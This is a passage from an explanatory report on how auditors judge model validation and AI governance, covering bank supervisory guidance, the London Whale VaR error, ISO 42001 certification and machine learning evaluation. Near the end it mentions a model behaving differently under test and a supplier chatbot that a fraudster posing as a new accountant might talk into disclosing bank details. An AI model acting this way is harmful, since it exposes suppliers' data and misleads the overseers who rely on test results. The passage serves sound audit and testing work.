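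The supervisors wanted internal audit staff to have "sufficient expertise in relevant modeling concepts" and to know how particular business lines use models, but they did not define "sufficient". The duties vary widely in how much modelling knowledge they require, and the last column of this table gives a rough estimate for each.

| Internal audit's duty under SR 11-7 | What an auditor could examine | Modelling knowledge needed |
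|---|---|---|
| Check that the model inventory is complete | Models that business units really use, compared with the list | Little |
| Check that validations are on time | Validation dates, compared with policy | Little |
| Evaluate limits on model use | Records of use, compared with approved purposes | Little |
| Test the procedures for updating models | Change records and approvals | Little |
| Evaluate the reliability of data | Model inputs, traced back to source systems | Some |
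| Judge validators' objectivity, competence and standing | Pay, reporting lines, experience, the fate of past findings | Some |
| Judge whether validators did the work properly | Validation reports and the tests behind them | A lot |

Internal auditors' own guidance divides the work in the same way. The IIA's *Auditing Model Risk Management*, a non-mandatory guide for financial firms, does not make auditors accountable for performing or repeating any of the model risk work. Under the guide, they must still understand the organisation's modelling methods well enough to assess how models are designed and operate. This is demanding for a generalist, and for a complicated model it requires nearly as much knowledge as a validator needs.

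### The guidance that replaced SR 11-7

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with joint guidance known as SR 26-2, set out in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The division of labour between model validation and internal audit is the same, but the supervisors ask for less and leave more to each bank.

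| | Federal Reserve and OCC, 2011 (SR 11-7) | Federal Reserve, 2026 (SR 26-2) |
|---|---|---|
| Internal audit's task | Assess the overall effectiveness of model risk management | Where internal audit has a role, generally evaluate whether practices are rigorous and effective |
| Internal auditors' skills | Sufficient expertise in modelling concepts | No mention |
| Who validates | Generally people with no part in development or use | Quality depends on the rigour of the review, not on organisational structure |
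| How often | Review at least once a year | Depends on the model and its use |
| Spreadsheets | Particularly prone to model risk | Simple arithmetic in them is not a model |
| Generative and agentic AI | No mention | Out of scope |
| Most relevant to | Banks of all sizes, in proportion to their use of models | Banks with over $30 billion in assets |

The sentence about organisational structure weakens the independence requirement less than it seems to. The supervisors had already written in 2011 that independence should be judged by actions and outcomes, and in 2026 they still expect challengers to be independent enough to stay objective. The new wording is awkward for auditors, though. If the structure reveals little about the quality of validation, they have to examine the rigour of the work itself, which is harder than checking an organisation chart, and the supervisors no longer mention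 the expertise this takes.

SR 26-2 is non-binding. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies state that they will not criticise a bank for failing to comply with it, though they may still act on violations of law or on unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk. An internal auditor who wants to hold a bank's managers to the old standard now has to find it in the bank's own policies. She has fewer official procedures to borrow from because the OCC also rescinded the model risk booklet in its examiners' handbook.

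The largest gap is in the third footnote, where the supervisors exclude agentic AI and generative AI (which produces text, images or code) because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Other machine learning models are still covered, so a bank that screens invoices with a model like the manufacturer's has guidance on validating it. If the bank uses an AI agent for the same job, it has no such guidance, and the footnote leaves it to work out suitable controls from its own risk management practices.

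The OCC (2026) announced in its April bulletin that the agencies would issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk management and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. They do not appear to have issued one by early December.

In November the OCC published *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework that sets out what its examiners should look at. The title is the US government's current term for AI. The OCC (2026) intends the framework mainly for generative and agentic systems and lists internal audit and independent challenge among its sixteen components. It also suggests that banks classify systems by the consequences of failure rather than by technical sophistication, since a simple agent that can start a payment may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. This is a sensible rule for planning audits, and a generalist can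 apply it. But the framework sets no expectations for banks, as the law firm Morrison Foerster noted in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

*U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (Tolomia, 2026) reported that the OCC and Federal Reserve were already asking about AI governance, vendors and kill switches in routine examinations. A bank's internal auditors can therefore expect questions about AI agents, but they have no official standard for auditing those agents.

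### Britain and Canada

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority gives internal auditors more detailed duties than SR 26-2 does. Its supervisory statement SS1/23 took effect in May 2024 for banks that have permission to set capital requirements with their own models. Internal auditors at these banks should verify that validation is adequate for the level of model risk, and that validators have the experience, expertise, standing and incentives to give an unbiased opinion. These duties are close to those in SR 11-7. They include assessing the validators, which is easier for a generalist than assessing the mathematics.

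The Canadian supervisor's revised Guideline E-23 differs more in scope. Issued in September 2025 to take effect in May 2027, it applies to insurers as well as banks and expressly includes models that use AI and machine learning. An auditor at a Canadian bank will have official guidance to use when checking who validated an AI model, while an auditor at an American bank has such guidance only if the model is neither generative nor agentic.

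### Judging rigour without being able to validate

In both versions of the US guidance, internal auditors have to decide whether validation is rigorous. Can they do that if they cannot validate a model themselves?

Generalist auditors can often show that a bank's model validation is not rigorous, even if they don't understand the models. Suppose the bank's validators reviewed 40 models last year. An auditor can find out how many models they tested with their own data, how many reviews led to a change, how long their findings stayed open, and whether any model went live before its review was finished. If the validators spent two days on each model and approved all 40 without restrictions, the auditor has good reason to doubt their rigour.

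It is much harder to show that validation is good. A validator might test the small business model on loans that the developers set aside, but from the same prosperous years as the rest of their data. He might document everything, raise six minor findings and see them all closed on time. His work would pass every procedural check but show almost nothing about how the model would perform in a recession, when the bank most needs it. To notice this, the auditor has to know that data set aside from the same period are a weak test.

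An auditor needs much less knowledge to review a validation than a validator needs to carry one out, because recognising that a test is missing is easier than designing one. A generalist could probably learn the dozen or so most common failings in credit models within a few months, and would then catch many bad validations. However, she would not know how to assess the validation of an unusual model, and might not realise it.

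A better solution for the riskiest models is for an outside specialist to repeat part of the validation on two or three of them. The purpose is to test the validators, not to approve the models again, so this does not conflict with the rule against duplication. If the specialist reaches different results, the auditor learns something about all the validators' work. Matching results give her some direct evidence that the work is sound, though only for the kinds of model sampled.

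Without help of this kind, a generalist should be willing to sign a statement that the validators did what the bank's policy requires, or that their work is inadequate for stated reasons. Calling the validation "rigorous" is a claim about technical quality, and somebody on the audit team has to be able to defend it. SR 26-2 doesn't change this, even though the supervisors dropped the sentence on auditors' expertise, because the IIA's rule on competence still applies to the bank's auditors.

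### The London Whale

JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion in 2012 on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the creditworthiness of companies. The case is an early test of the arrangement, because SR 11-7 was nine months old when that year began. The bank's chief investment office made the trades, which were so large that one trader became known as "the London Whale". A management task force at the bank reported on the losses in January 2013, and staff of the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* that March.

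The office measured its risk by value at risk (VaR), an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should exceed only rarely, such as on one day in twenty. In January 2012 the office was over its VaR limit. At the end of that month the bank gave it a new VaR model that halved its measured risk overnight, according to Insider Monkey's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*, a summary of the Senate investigation.

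Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) reported that part of the reduction came from an error the task force found in a spreadsheet formula. According to Forensic Legibility, a website of case studies, the formula should have divided the change in a rate by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum. If a rate rises from 100 to 110, dividing the change of 10 by the average of 105 gives 9.5 percent, while dividing it by the sum of 210 gives 4.8 percent. Because the sum of two numbers is always twice their average, the spreadsheet halved every change it measured and made the market look half as volatile as it was. The overall VaR may have halved for other reasons too, since the new model also used a different method.

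An auditor with the written specification and a calculator could have found this error, because re-performance, the strongest test of an ordinary control, works well on a formula. Under SR 26-2, simple spreadsheet arithmetic is not a model. The VaR calculation as a whole would surely still count as one, but a bank that reads the definition narrowly could leave the spreadsheets that feed its models outside its validation programme.

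The bank's model reviewers had found that it calculated VaR on spreadsheets and that the process was "error prone", according to CFO, a magazine for finance executives. A risk committee approved the model anyway, and the bank never automated the calculation. The OCC later called the implementation "shocking", according to Insider Monkey. In SR 11-7's terms, the reviewers had the competence to notice the problem but lacked the influence to delay the model until the problem was fixed.

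Several other warning signs were visible without any mathematics.

- The office that was over its limit could propose a change to the way the bank measured its compliance. Forensic Legibility regards this as the structural fault in the case, and it is hard to disagree. An auditor could have asked who requested the new model and how close they were to their limit at the time.
- The risk staff were weak. Some of the office's risk managers did not feel independent enough to challenge its practices, its risk committee met infrequently, and its new chief risk officer was still learning the job while the traders built the positions, as CFO reported from the task force's findings.
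- Two models disagreed. Another risk model had indicated that losses could reach $6.3 billion, and Insider Monkey relates that a risk manager in the office dismissed the figure as "garbage". An auditor could not have said which model was right. She could have established that nobody had properly investigated the difference, which SR 11-7 required.
- The Federal Reserve and OCC had told banks that adjust a model to test the old and new versions side by side against actual results. An auditor could have asked to see that comparison.

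On 30 March 2012, JPMorgan's internal auditors rated the London credit portfolio's market risk and valuation practices as needing improvement. They reported, among other things, that the bank's model reviewers had not reviewed a number of the models in use. Any generalist could find this by comparing a list of the models in use with a list of those reviewed. But the position had grown so fast that the finding came too late to help. The report came two months after the bank introduced its new VaR model, and managers had already stopped the trading earlier in March.

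A bank could require model owners to notify internal audit whenever they change a model that measures compliance with a limit. The auditors would then look at the change within days instead of waiting for the next planned audit. Very few models measure compliance with a limit, so the extra work would be modest.

This case shows that a serious validation failure can leave plenty of evidence that someone who cannot validate models can recognize. It does not show that generalists can catch most model failures, because people who already know about a loss can easily pick the relevant warnings out of the file. In January 2012 the same auditors also had the rest of a very large bank to examine, no doubt including other models that had unfinished upgrades and overworked risk managers but went on to cause no losses.

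### What research on banks' models has found

Validation reports are confidential, so outsiders can't easily study how good validation is. Economists have instead compared banks' risk estimates with what happened later. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, in *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (2017), found that banks' trading losses exceeded their reported risk levels more often in the quarter after their equity capital fell. Behn, Haselmann and Vig, in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2022), used data on individual loans in Germany, where regulators had begun to let banks set capital requirements with their own models. They found that banks systematically underreported their risk, and that those with more to gain did so more.

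Neither study measured validation directly, so neither shows whether the validators were incompetent, overruled or never consulted. But large banks had validators and supervisors checking these models, and the errors still tended to favor the bank, which suggests that validation did not remove the bias. It therefore makes sense for internal auditors to sort models by who benefits from an error and to start with those whose owners would gain from a low estimate. Generalists have the knowledge of the business needed to do this.

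No study appears to have tested whether banks validate their models better when their internal auditors know more about modelling. Supervisors could do such a study, since they see both the validation reports and the audit files.

### Firms with no validation team

Most organisations that use machine learning are not large banks and have nobody whose job is to validate models. At the manufacturer, the data team built and tested the invoice model, and the internal auditors are the only other people with a duty to question it. How much of the banks' arrangement can such a firm copy?

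An organisation can copy banks' separation of model building from testing for less money than it might expect. The Federal Reserve and OCC accepted that developers may do some of the validation work, provided that an independent party reviews it critically and does some additional checking. For one model, the independent work could take a contractor two or three weeks. The OCC has also told community banks that they need not validate models every year, and that examiners will not criticise them for the frequency alone if it suits their risks, according to FindKnowDo's *OCC Updates Exam Policies to Reduce Burdens for Community Banks*.

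The auditors might offer to be the independent party. The IIA allows for this where independent validation is impractical and the developers or users have to test their own model. Someone independent, such as internal audit, should then review the results. This works if an auditor can read a test report critically. It also reduces the team's independence, because under SR 11-7 an auditor who takes part in validation should not then assess the whole framework. In a function of four or five people, that could exclude the only person who understands the subject from the audit where her knowledge is most needed. It is better to pay for the contractor and keep the auditor available for that audit.

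Outcomes analysis transfers well. The manufacturer can record every duplicate payment it later discovers, for example through a supplier's refund, and check whether the model had held the invoice. A generalist can verify that someone keeps this record and acts on it. But the record omits duplicates that nobody discovers, so the model's catch rate will look better than it is. To correct for that, the manufacturer would have to search a random sample of the invoices the model let through for duplicates.

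At a bank, frequent overrides suggest a poor credit model. An auditor who applied that test to the manufacturer's model would report a fault even if the model met both of its targets, because duplicates are so rare that staff would still override it and release about four in five of the invoices it holds.

If the manufacturer had bought its model, the advice in SR 11-7 on vendors would help. A bank should ask the vendor for test results and the model's limitations, then validate its own use of the product with its own data. The bank may not see the code, so it has to rely more on sensitivity tests and benchmarks. The manufacturer could submit 50 invoices with known faults and see which ones the product holds. Its auditors could run this test themselves with a little help choosing the faults.

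The manufacturer will find the validators' influence hardest to copy. At a bank, control staff should have the authority to restrict a model, and everyone knows that an examiner may read their report. A contractor at the manufacturer has neither advantage and leaves after three weeks. The audit committee can supply some of the missing authority by deciding that, while a serious finding from the contractor is open, the invoice model may not go live and nobody may change its threshold. It should put this in writing before the test, because the payments director will find it much harder to agree once he has seen the results.

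## What an ISO 42001 audit examines and who may carry it out

The manufacturer has no bank supervisor to tell it how to manage its models, but it can adopt a published standard. The best known is ISO/IEC 42001, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, issued in December 2023. India adopted the text unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001 : 2023* (2024), and SIST (2026), the Slovenian standards body, has published it as a European standard. According to BSI, a British certification body that sells audits against the standard, 26 percent of organisations report taking steps to align with it.

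The standard is about management systems, which ISO (2023) defines as the connected parts of an organisation that set policies and objectives, together with the processes for achieving them. Any organisation that provides or uses AI can apply the standard, whether it built its models or bought them. An auditor using the standard examines governance and controls, and learns how a model behaves mostly from the organisation's own records.

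### What the company has to produce

| Part of the standard | What the company must do | At the manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| Scope (clause 4.3) | Decide and document what the system covers | The invoice model, the payment software and the staff who review held invoices |
| AI policy (5.2) | Have top management set the direction for AI | A short policy from the chief executive |
| Risk assessment (6.1.2) | Identify and rank AI risks by a repeatable method | Missed duplicates, altered data, dismissed alarms |
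| Statement of applicability (6.1.3) | List the necessary controls and justify what is in and what is out | A spreadsheet with a reason on every line |
| Impact assessment (6.1.4) | Work out the consequences for individuals, groups and society | A small supplier cannot pay wages because the model held its invoice |
| Internal audit (9.2) | Audit the management system at planned intervals | A yearly audit |
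| Management review (9.3) | Have top management consider audit results and performance | A minuted meeting |
| Corrective action (10.2) | Fix failures, deal with their causes and check the fix | A log of failures, owners and dates |

Most of this is familiar to anyone who has audited information security or quality, because ISO uses the same structure for all its management system standards. The impact assessment is the part least familiar to many internal auditors, because it deals with harm to people outside the company.

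Annex A lists the standard's 38 controls under nine objectives. Mohandas points out that a company need not adopt them all, as long as it justifies its choices in the statement of applicability. Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* likewise tells customers that the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls". Two certified companies may therefore have quite different controls, so an auditor should first read the statement of applicability, where the exclusions are usually more interesting than the inclusions.

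### One control, from paper to finding

Control A.6.2.4 covers verification (checking that a system meets its specification) and validation (checking that it suits its intended use). The company must define and document how it will do both, and specify the criteria. The guidance in Annex B, which the Bureau of Indian Standards reprints in full, suggests covering test methods, the choice of test data and the conditions for release, including acceptable error rates.

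An auditor could follow the control through the manufacturer like this.

1. She looks for it in the statement of applicability. If the company has excluded it, she asks why. "The vendor tests the model" would be a poor reason at a company that relies on the model to stop bad payments.
2. She asks for the test procedure. The data team must test every release on 100 known duplicates and 5,000 good invoices. It may launch the release only if the model catches at least 90 of the duplicates and holds no more than 100 of the good invoices.
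3. She asks for the records. The company released four versions in 2026, so she takes all four and requests the test report, version number and sign-off for each.
4. She compares the sign-off dates with the release log. The third version went live on a Tuesday, and the head of data signed its test report on the Thursday.
5. She checks what happened next. If the company has since blocked releases that lack a signed report, she looks at whether the block worked for the fourth version.

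The first two steps test the control's design, and the rest test its operation. The late signature is a nonconformity, ISO's term for a failure to meet a requirement. What the auditor does about it depends on whom she works for. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from the Indian board that accredits certifiers, contains the rules for certification auditors. They must tie each nonconformity to a specific requirement and set out the evidence, but must not suggest its cause or a solution, which the client has to work out. An internal auditor following the IIA's standards is supposed to look for the cause, so her report should be more useful to the head of data.

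None of this takes any statistics. A generalist could do it in a few days.

### How a company can conform with a bad model

Suppose the test report for the current version shows that the model caught 93 of the 100 duplicates and held 60 of the 5,000 good invoices, so it passes easily. But 90 of the duplicates were exact copies of earlier invoices, and the model caught all of them. The other ten had an altered invoice number, and the model caught only three of those.

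Suppose that half of the 200 duplicates the company actually receives each year have altered numbers. At the same rates, the model catches all 100 exact copies but only 30 of the altered ones. Its true catch rate is 65 percent, and the company pays 70 invoices twice even though all its documentation is in order.

A sharp auditor could object, because the guidance in Annex B covers how well test data represent the intended use. But she would first have to suspect that the test file was unrepresentative, and the data team might satisfy her with a paragraph asserting that it was representative.

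The company also chooses its own pass mark, because ISO sets no error rate for any use of AI. If the manufacturer had written 60 percent into its procedure, a model that catches 65 percent would pass on a perfectly representative test. A company can even conform while it goes on paying duplicates after discovering the problem. If it logs the 65 percent, plans to retrain the model and has the right manager accept the risk in the meantime, it has done more or less what the standard requires.

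*ISO 42001 for Internal Auditors*, a vendor's guide, explains that an ISO 42001 audit checks whether the management system operates as required, not whether any model meets a performance benchmark. Speeki, a company that publishes guides to the standard, warns that certification does not mean anyone has approved or validated each AI system.

That is right as a warning to boards, but it slightly understates what the standard covers. ISO defines performance to include the results a company gets from using AI systems. According to NABCB, one objective of a certification audit is to determine whether the company has achieved the objectives it set for its AI management system. If the manufacturer adopts "catch 90 percent of duplicates in live payments" as an objective, the auditors have to ask for live results, and 65 percent is a failure. An objective such as "use AI responsibly in finance" is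 too vague for anyone to show that the company failed to meet it.

The audit is therefore about as strict as the company's own objectives, and a company that wants a quick certificate has an incentive to keep them vague. An audit committee can correct this without technical knowledge by requiring numerical objectives before the audit begins.

### The required internal audit and the optional certificate

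Every company that claims to conform to ISO 42001 must carry out internal audits under clause 9.2. These audits check whether the management system meets the standard's requirements and the company's own, and whether the company runs it effectively. The company plans the audits, sets their scope and criteria, picks auditors who can be impartial, and reports the results to the relevant managers.

An ISO 42001 internal audit need not involve the internal audit function. Under ISO's definition, the organisation can do the audit itself or have an outside party do it on its behalf. At the manufacturer, a compliance manager from another division could do it and report to the finance director, and the board might never see the result. A director who hears that the company has had its ISO 42001 internal audit should ask who did it and who read the report.

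Certification is optional, and an outside body does it. The certifier first examines the design of the management system on paper and decides whether the client is ready for the second stage. In that stage, it checks whether the client has put the system into practice and follows its own policies. It returns for smaller surveillance audits in each of the next two years and for a full recertification audit in the third.

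To protect its impartiality, the certifier may not advise a client on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management, or carry out the client's internal audits. NABCB's checklist expressly forbids getting around the ban on internal audits by calling them inspections or assessments. The certifier must still report on the client's internal audit process, so a weak internal audit can lead to a finding against the company.

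Certification auditors must use interviews, observation, and reviews of documents and records. They may also use other methods, but re-performance, which the PCAOB ranks as the strongest test of a control, is not required. They can therefore complete the audit without anyone running the model.

Before the audit, the client tells the certifier which confidential material it will withhold, such as source code or raw data. The certifier then decides whether it can still do an adequate audit, and must refuse to start if it cannot. This rule is reasonable, but it leaves a difficult technical judgment to a firm that loses the job if it refuses.

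### What the two kinds of auditor must know

For the first year and a half after ISO/IEC 42001 was published, certifiers had no published international standard specific to auditing AI management systems. ISO (2025) published one in July 2025, ISO/IEC 42006, which adds to the general rules for certification bodies. *New standard for firms certifying AI management systems*, from the English accountancy institute ICAEW, says the standard's aims are consumer confidence and more consistent audits, and lists auditors' competence among the factors that affect audit quality.

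Internal auditors can use ISO 19011, the general guidance on auditing management systems. In the 2018 edition, ISO advises auditors to rely on evidence and to be independent of the activity they audit where practicable. The members of an audit team should have the necessary knowledge of the subject and sector between them. A training vendor, Auditor Training Online, already advertises a course based on a 2026 edition.

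| | Internal auditor (clause 9.2 and ISO 19011) | Certification auditor (ISO/IEC 42006) |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of AI | Whatever the company decides the audit needs | Each auditor: AI concepts and the AI life cycle. The team: machine learning, bias, data quality, impact assessment and all the Annex A controls |
| Work experience | No fixed minimum | Four years in IT or data protection, and at least one year related to AI systems |
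| Training | No fixed minimum | 24 hours, including audits of AI management systems |
| Audit experience | No fixed minimum | Ten audit days or three management system audits in the past five years |
| Independence | Objective and impartial, but may be a colleague | No consulting or internal audits for the client |

The manufacturer's purchasing auditors could carry out the clause 9.2 audit, but a certifier could not send them to do the certification audit. Although ISO is flexible, the IIA's rule on competence still applies to them, so their chief audit executive has to decide which parts of the work they can do.

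ISO/IEC 42006 is stricter than anything the IIA asks of people who audit AI, but it falls well short of requiring a machine learning tester. The required year of work "related to AI systems" could be spent negotiating contracts for chatbots. NABCB's checklist does not require individual auditors to have experience of every area of AI, as long as the team can cover the scope. Knowing about machine learning should help a team question the manufacturer's test file, but it is not equivalent to experience of building one.

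A certifier can add a technical expert to the audit team, but the expert works under an auditor's direction and may not act as an auditor. This would be the natural way to bring in someone who can judge a test, though the certifier largely decides whether to do it.

The requirements for team leaders are less strict for now. A leader normally needs audit experience under someone who has conducted at least three ISO 42001 audits. For up to two years after the year of publication, three information security audits can replace the three ISO 42001 audits. Under these rules, a team leader in 2026 may be new to auditing AI management.

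### Anthropic's certificate

Several frontier developers have certificates or refer to the standard in their sales material. Anthropic (2025), the developer of the Claude models, announced its certification on 13 January 2025. It was certified by Schellman Compliance, which is accredited by the ANSI National Accreditation Board in the US. ISO had not yet published ISO/IEC 42006, so that standard's final requirements for auditors could not have applied.

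Anthropic describes its ISO 42001 certificate as independent validation that it has a comprehensive framework for identifying, assessing and mitigating risks. The announcement does not list the products or activities the certificate covers, and directs readers to Anthropic's Trust Center for the certificate. An Anthropic support page lists the standard among the credentials for commercial products, such as Claude for Work and the API, and sends consumer users elsewhere. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) records the certification but gives no scope.

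A customer who reads only these pages cannot tell whether the certified system covers the training of new models, the safety evaluations or Anthropic's use of Claude in its own research. Anyone relying on the certification should get the certificate itself, which should at least narrow this down because certifiers have to state the scope without being misleading or ambiguous.

Anthropic also lists "rigorous testing and monitoring to verify systems behave as intended" among the key elements of its framework. Schellman's ISO 42001 audit supports the claim that Anthropic has processes for testing and monitoring and that the auditors found them in use. It does not verify how Claude behaves or produce an error rate for any Claude model. A new model does not need a new certificate, and Anthropic has released several models since January 2025.

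A-LIGN's *Certificate of Registration* (2025), issued to the software company Automation Anywhere, gives a full example of the wording. The scope covers all the company's AI-based automation products for customers, including AI agents and models from outside suppliers. A-LIGN names the departments involved, identifies the statement of applicability as version 1.2, of 4 June 2025, and adds that the certificate "shall in no way imply" that the company's products, processes or services are certified.

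The controls are listed in the statement of applicability, so a customer has to ask for that as well. Some companies offer more. Microsoft, for example, lets customers read both the certificate and the audit report for Microsoft 365 Copilot.

EY CertifyPoint (2025) gives a blunter warning in a certificate for Google's business continuity system, which falls under a different ISO standard but involves the same kind of audit. The firm says that because the work is based on samples, nobody should take the certificate as "any form of assurance" about how well the organisation performs. This warning is relevant to directors who equate certification with assurance.

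The scope of certification varies a lot between companies, though the certification badge looks much the same whatever it covers. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, has certification for four named services. Google Cloud lists its cloud platform, its Workspace office software and the Gemini app. OpenAI's *Security & privacy* describes a management system that covers its consumer and business products and models, and shows a badge but does not name the certifier. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), a table for customers showing which products each audit covers, has no column for ISO 42001.

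### Do certified companies have fewer incidents?

The companies' own announcements do not resolve this. AWS reported that its first surveillance audit, in November 2025, ended with no findings. IBM obtained certification for its Granite models in under three months with no nonconformities, which it regards as evidence of its mature governance. These audits examined management systems, and neither company compares the results with a count of incidents. A clean result is also hard to interpret because it could come from an excellent company or an undemanding auditor.

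A fair comparison of certified and uncertified companies would be difficult. AWS says it was the first major cloud provider to announce a certificate, in November 2024, so even the early adopters have only about two years of experience. The companies that applied first probably had better controls to begin with. Certification may even raise the number of recorded incidents, because a company that starts keeping a proper log will record incidents it used to miss.

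A good study of whether certification prevents incidents would follow similar companies certified at different times and count the incidents reported by outsiders, such as regulators and customers. Without such evidence, a board should not assume that a certificate prevents incidents, even if the audit found no problems.

### Is the standard worth adopting?

ISO 42001 is useful to many companies, mainly because they have few governance criteria of their own. The standard supplies these, but it doesn't supply criteria for error rates. It also gives purchasing staff, data scientists and vendors a shared meaning for terms like "impact assessment", which prevents a lot of argument.

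The paperwork is also useful after something goes wrong. If the manufacturer has followed the standard and discovers 70 double payments, a generalist can find out in a morning who approved the model, what test the approval was based on, and whether anyone had flagged the risk.

The case against the audit is that people can mistake the work it involves for evidence that the model works. Justifying controls also takes time that a data team could spend looking for altered invoice numbers. Managers who have a certificate may be harder to persuade to pay for a test.

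A more serious weakness is that the client chooses the scope. ISO/IEC 42006 requires the certifier to ensure that the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system. This stops a company from certifying only part of a system, but it does not clearly stop the manufacturer from certifying a chatbot that answers suppliers' questions and leaving out the invoice model. The manufacturer could then truthfully say it had an ISO 42001 certificate. Certifiers must forbid clients to imply that a certificate covers activities outside its scope, but few people who see a certification badge will look up what it covers.

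The manufacturer can get most of the benefit without a certificate. It should put the invoice model in scope, write the 90 percent target into its objectives and have its own auditors do the clause 9.2 audit. Unless its customers insist on certification, the certifier's fee would be better spent on a contractor who can measure how many altered duplicates the model misses.

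## What it takes to test a machine learning system

Suppose the manufacturer pays for the contractor. She will run an evaluation, and the internal auditors will have to decide how far to rely on her report. The invoice model is fairly easy to evaluate, because every invoice either is a duplicate or isn't. For a harder case, suppose the company also runs a chatbot, built on a vendor's frontier model, that answers about 20,000 questions a year from suppliers about their payments. The chatbot can look up supplier records, and the finance director most fears that it will give one supplier's bank details to someone else.

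Evaluating either system takes seven steps. A generalist can help with each step but can finish very few alone.

| Step | What a generalist can re-perform | What to check in the documents | What needs a specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the claim | Compare the claim with how staff use the system | The version, purpose and users in the test plan | Whether any test could support the claim |
| Define failure | Classify 20 outputs using the written definition | Whether the definition predates the results | Kinds of failure that nobody has listed |
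| Choose test cases | Redraw a random sample | The source and date of each case | Whether the cases represent real use |
| Run the system | Repeat some cases on the live system | Logs of the settings and exact inputs | Whether the set-up suits the claim |
| Grade the outputs | Regrade a sample where the right answer is plain | The grader's instructions and error rates | Technical answers, and corrections for a biased grader |
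| Infer a rate | Recount the failures and recalculate the limit | Dropped, repeated or similar cases | How strongly similar cases are correlated |
| Judge whether the result carries over | Compare the test cases with last month's real ones | Changes since the test | Whether the system behaves differently under test |

### Stating the claim and defining failure

The contractor can test whether the version of the chatbot released on 1 October gives bank details to people who have no right to them, when they ask in the ways a supplier or a fraudster might. Nobody can test the broader claim that the chatbot is safe. A generalist is well placed to write the specific claim, because it is a criterion like any other.

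The company should define failure just as carefully, and before it sees any results, since a tester who decides afterwards can turn failures into passes. For example, it should decide whether the chatbot has disclosed anything if it confirms an account number that the questioner typed in, or if it gives only the last four digits. Two auditors can try out the definition by classifying the same 20 answers separately. If they disagree about five of them, the definition needs more work.

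Researchers often neglect this step too. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models, the kind of model behind chatbots. A benchmark is a published set of test tasks with a scoring method. The reviewers found that 78 percent of the papers defined what they were measuring, but that experts dispute almost half of those definitions. Only 53 percent offered evidence of construct validity, meaning that the score reflects what it is supposed to. These percentages are rough, because reviewers agreed only moderately when two of them coded the same paper. Even so, an auditor with no machine learning background can readily use the review's checklist to check whether a test report defines the thing tested, states what it leaves out and explains how the testers chose their cases.

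### Choosing the test cases

To support a claim about everyday use, the contractor should draw real questions at random from the chatbot's log. An auditor can easily check that she did. Only 17 percent of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used any random sampling.

A random sample is nearly useless for testing the claim about bank details. If one question in 1,000 is an attempt to get somebody else's details, 60 random questions will usually contain no attempts. The contractor has to write the attempts herself, so she measures the failure rate among her own attempts. To estimate disclosures per year from that rate, someone would have to know how often real people try and how closely their attempts resemble hers.

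Test cases can also be faulty. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent to inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The agent reported major faults, such as ambiguous instructions or wrong answer keys, in 25.7 percent of the tasks and in 42.2 percent of those on safety and alignment. The agent also makes mistakes. On three benchmarks whose known faults had been listed by other people, between 41 and 58 percent of its findings closely matched the lists, though the lists may be incomplete. Even if half of the reported faults were false alarms, more than a tenth of the tasks would be faulty. Wang and colleagues argue that generalists cannot find such faults because the experts who write the tasks leave their assumptions unstated. That is probably right for programming tasks, but it is less true of a question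 about when the manufacturer will pay an invoice.

Sound test cases lose their value if the developers trained the model on them, which researchers call contamination. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) describes an experiment in which four public base models (models that have not had their final training) were given a few solved examples and a question, then allowed to keep writing. After answering, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out further questions from the same test in order, with the correct answers and even a typing error from the original. It reproduced 96 percent of the problems in HumanEval, a programming benchmark. Marking every leaked item wrong lowered the model's average over 20 benchmarks from 85.2 to 68.6 and moved it from first to last of the four. This adjustment is harsh, because the model might have solved some of those problems anyway.

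Contamination may matter less for comparing models. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) covers 47 models and finds that contamination mostly raised their scores by similar amounts, so the rankings seldom changed. This is somewhat reassuring for a buyer choosing between vendors, but not for an auditor checking a score against a fixed target of 90 percent, because contamination may raise a failing score enough to pass.

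Ordinary development records will not reveal contamination. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) explains that a contaminated model's training error falls and its benchmark accuracy rises, as they would if the model had improved. The developers can therefore sign every form in good faith without knowing about the contamination. For the invoice model, a generalist can match invoice numbers between the training and test files, but this misses a copy with an altered number. For the chatbot, nobody at the manufacturer can see the vendor's training data. The easiest defence is to test on questions that people wrote after the vendor finished the model, and an auditor can confirm the dates.

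### Running the system

A model's score depends on its settings, its instructions, the tools it may use and how the testers process its answers. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had a published score of 32.3 percent on CritPt, a set of 70 research-level physics problems. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran the same model on 56 of those problems without changing the wording, used their own experts' answers as the key, and got a score of 82.6 percent. They attribute most of the gap to differences in evaluation.

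Small changes to a task can also affect the results. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated an earlier comparison on 89 programming tasks, using versions with slightly different requirements or starting code. The score of one model, Kimi-K3.1-Pro, fell from 83.8 to 68.0 percent. The altered tasks may be somewhat harder, but a drop of that size suggests the model had partly learned the familiar versions. The contractor should therefore word each question to the chatbot in several ways. The chatbot may refuse a blunt request for bank details but grant the same request from someone who claims to be the supplier's new accountant.

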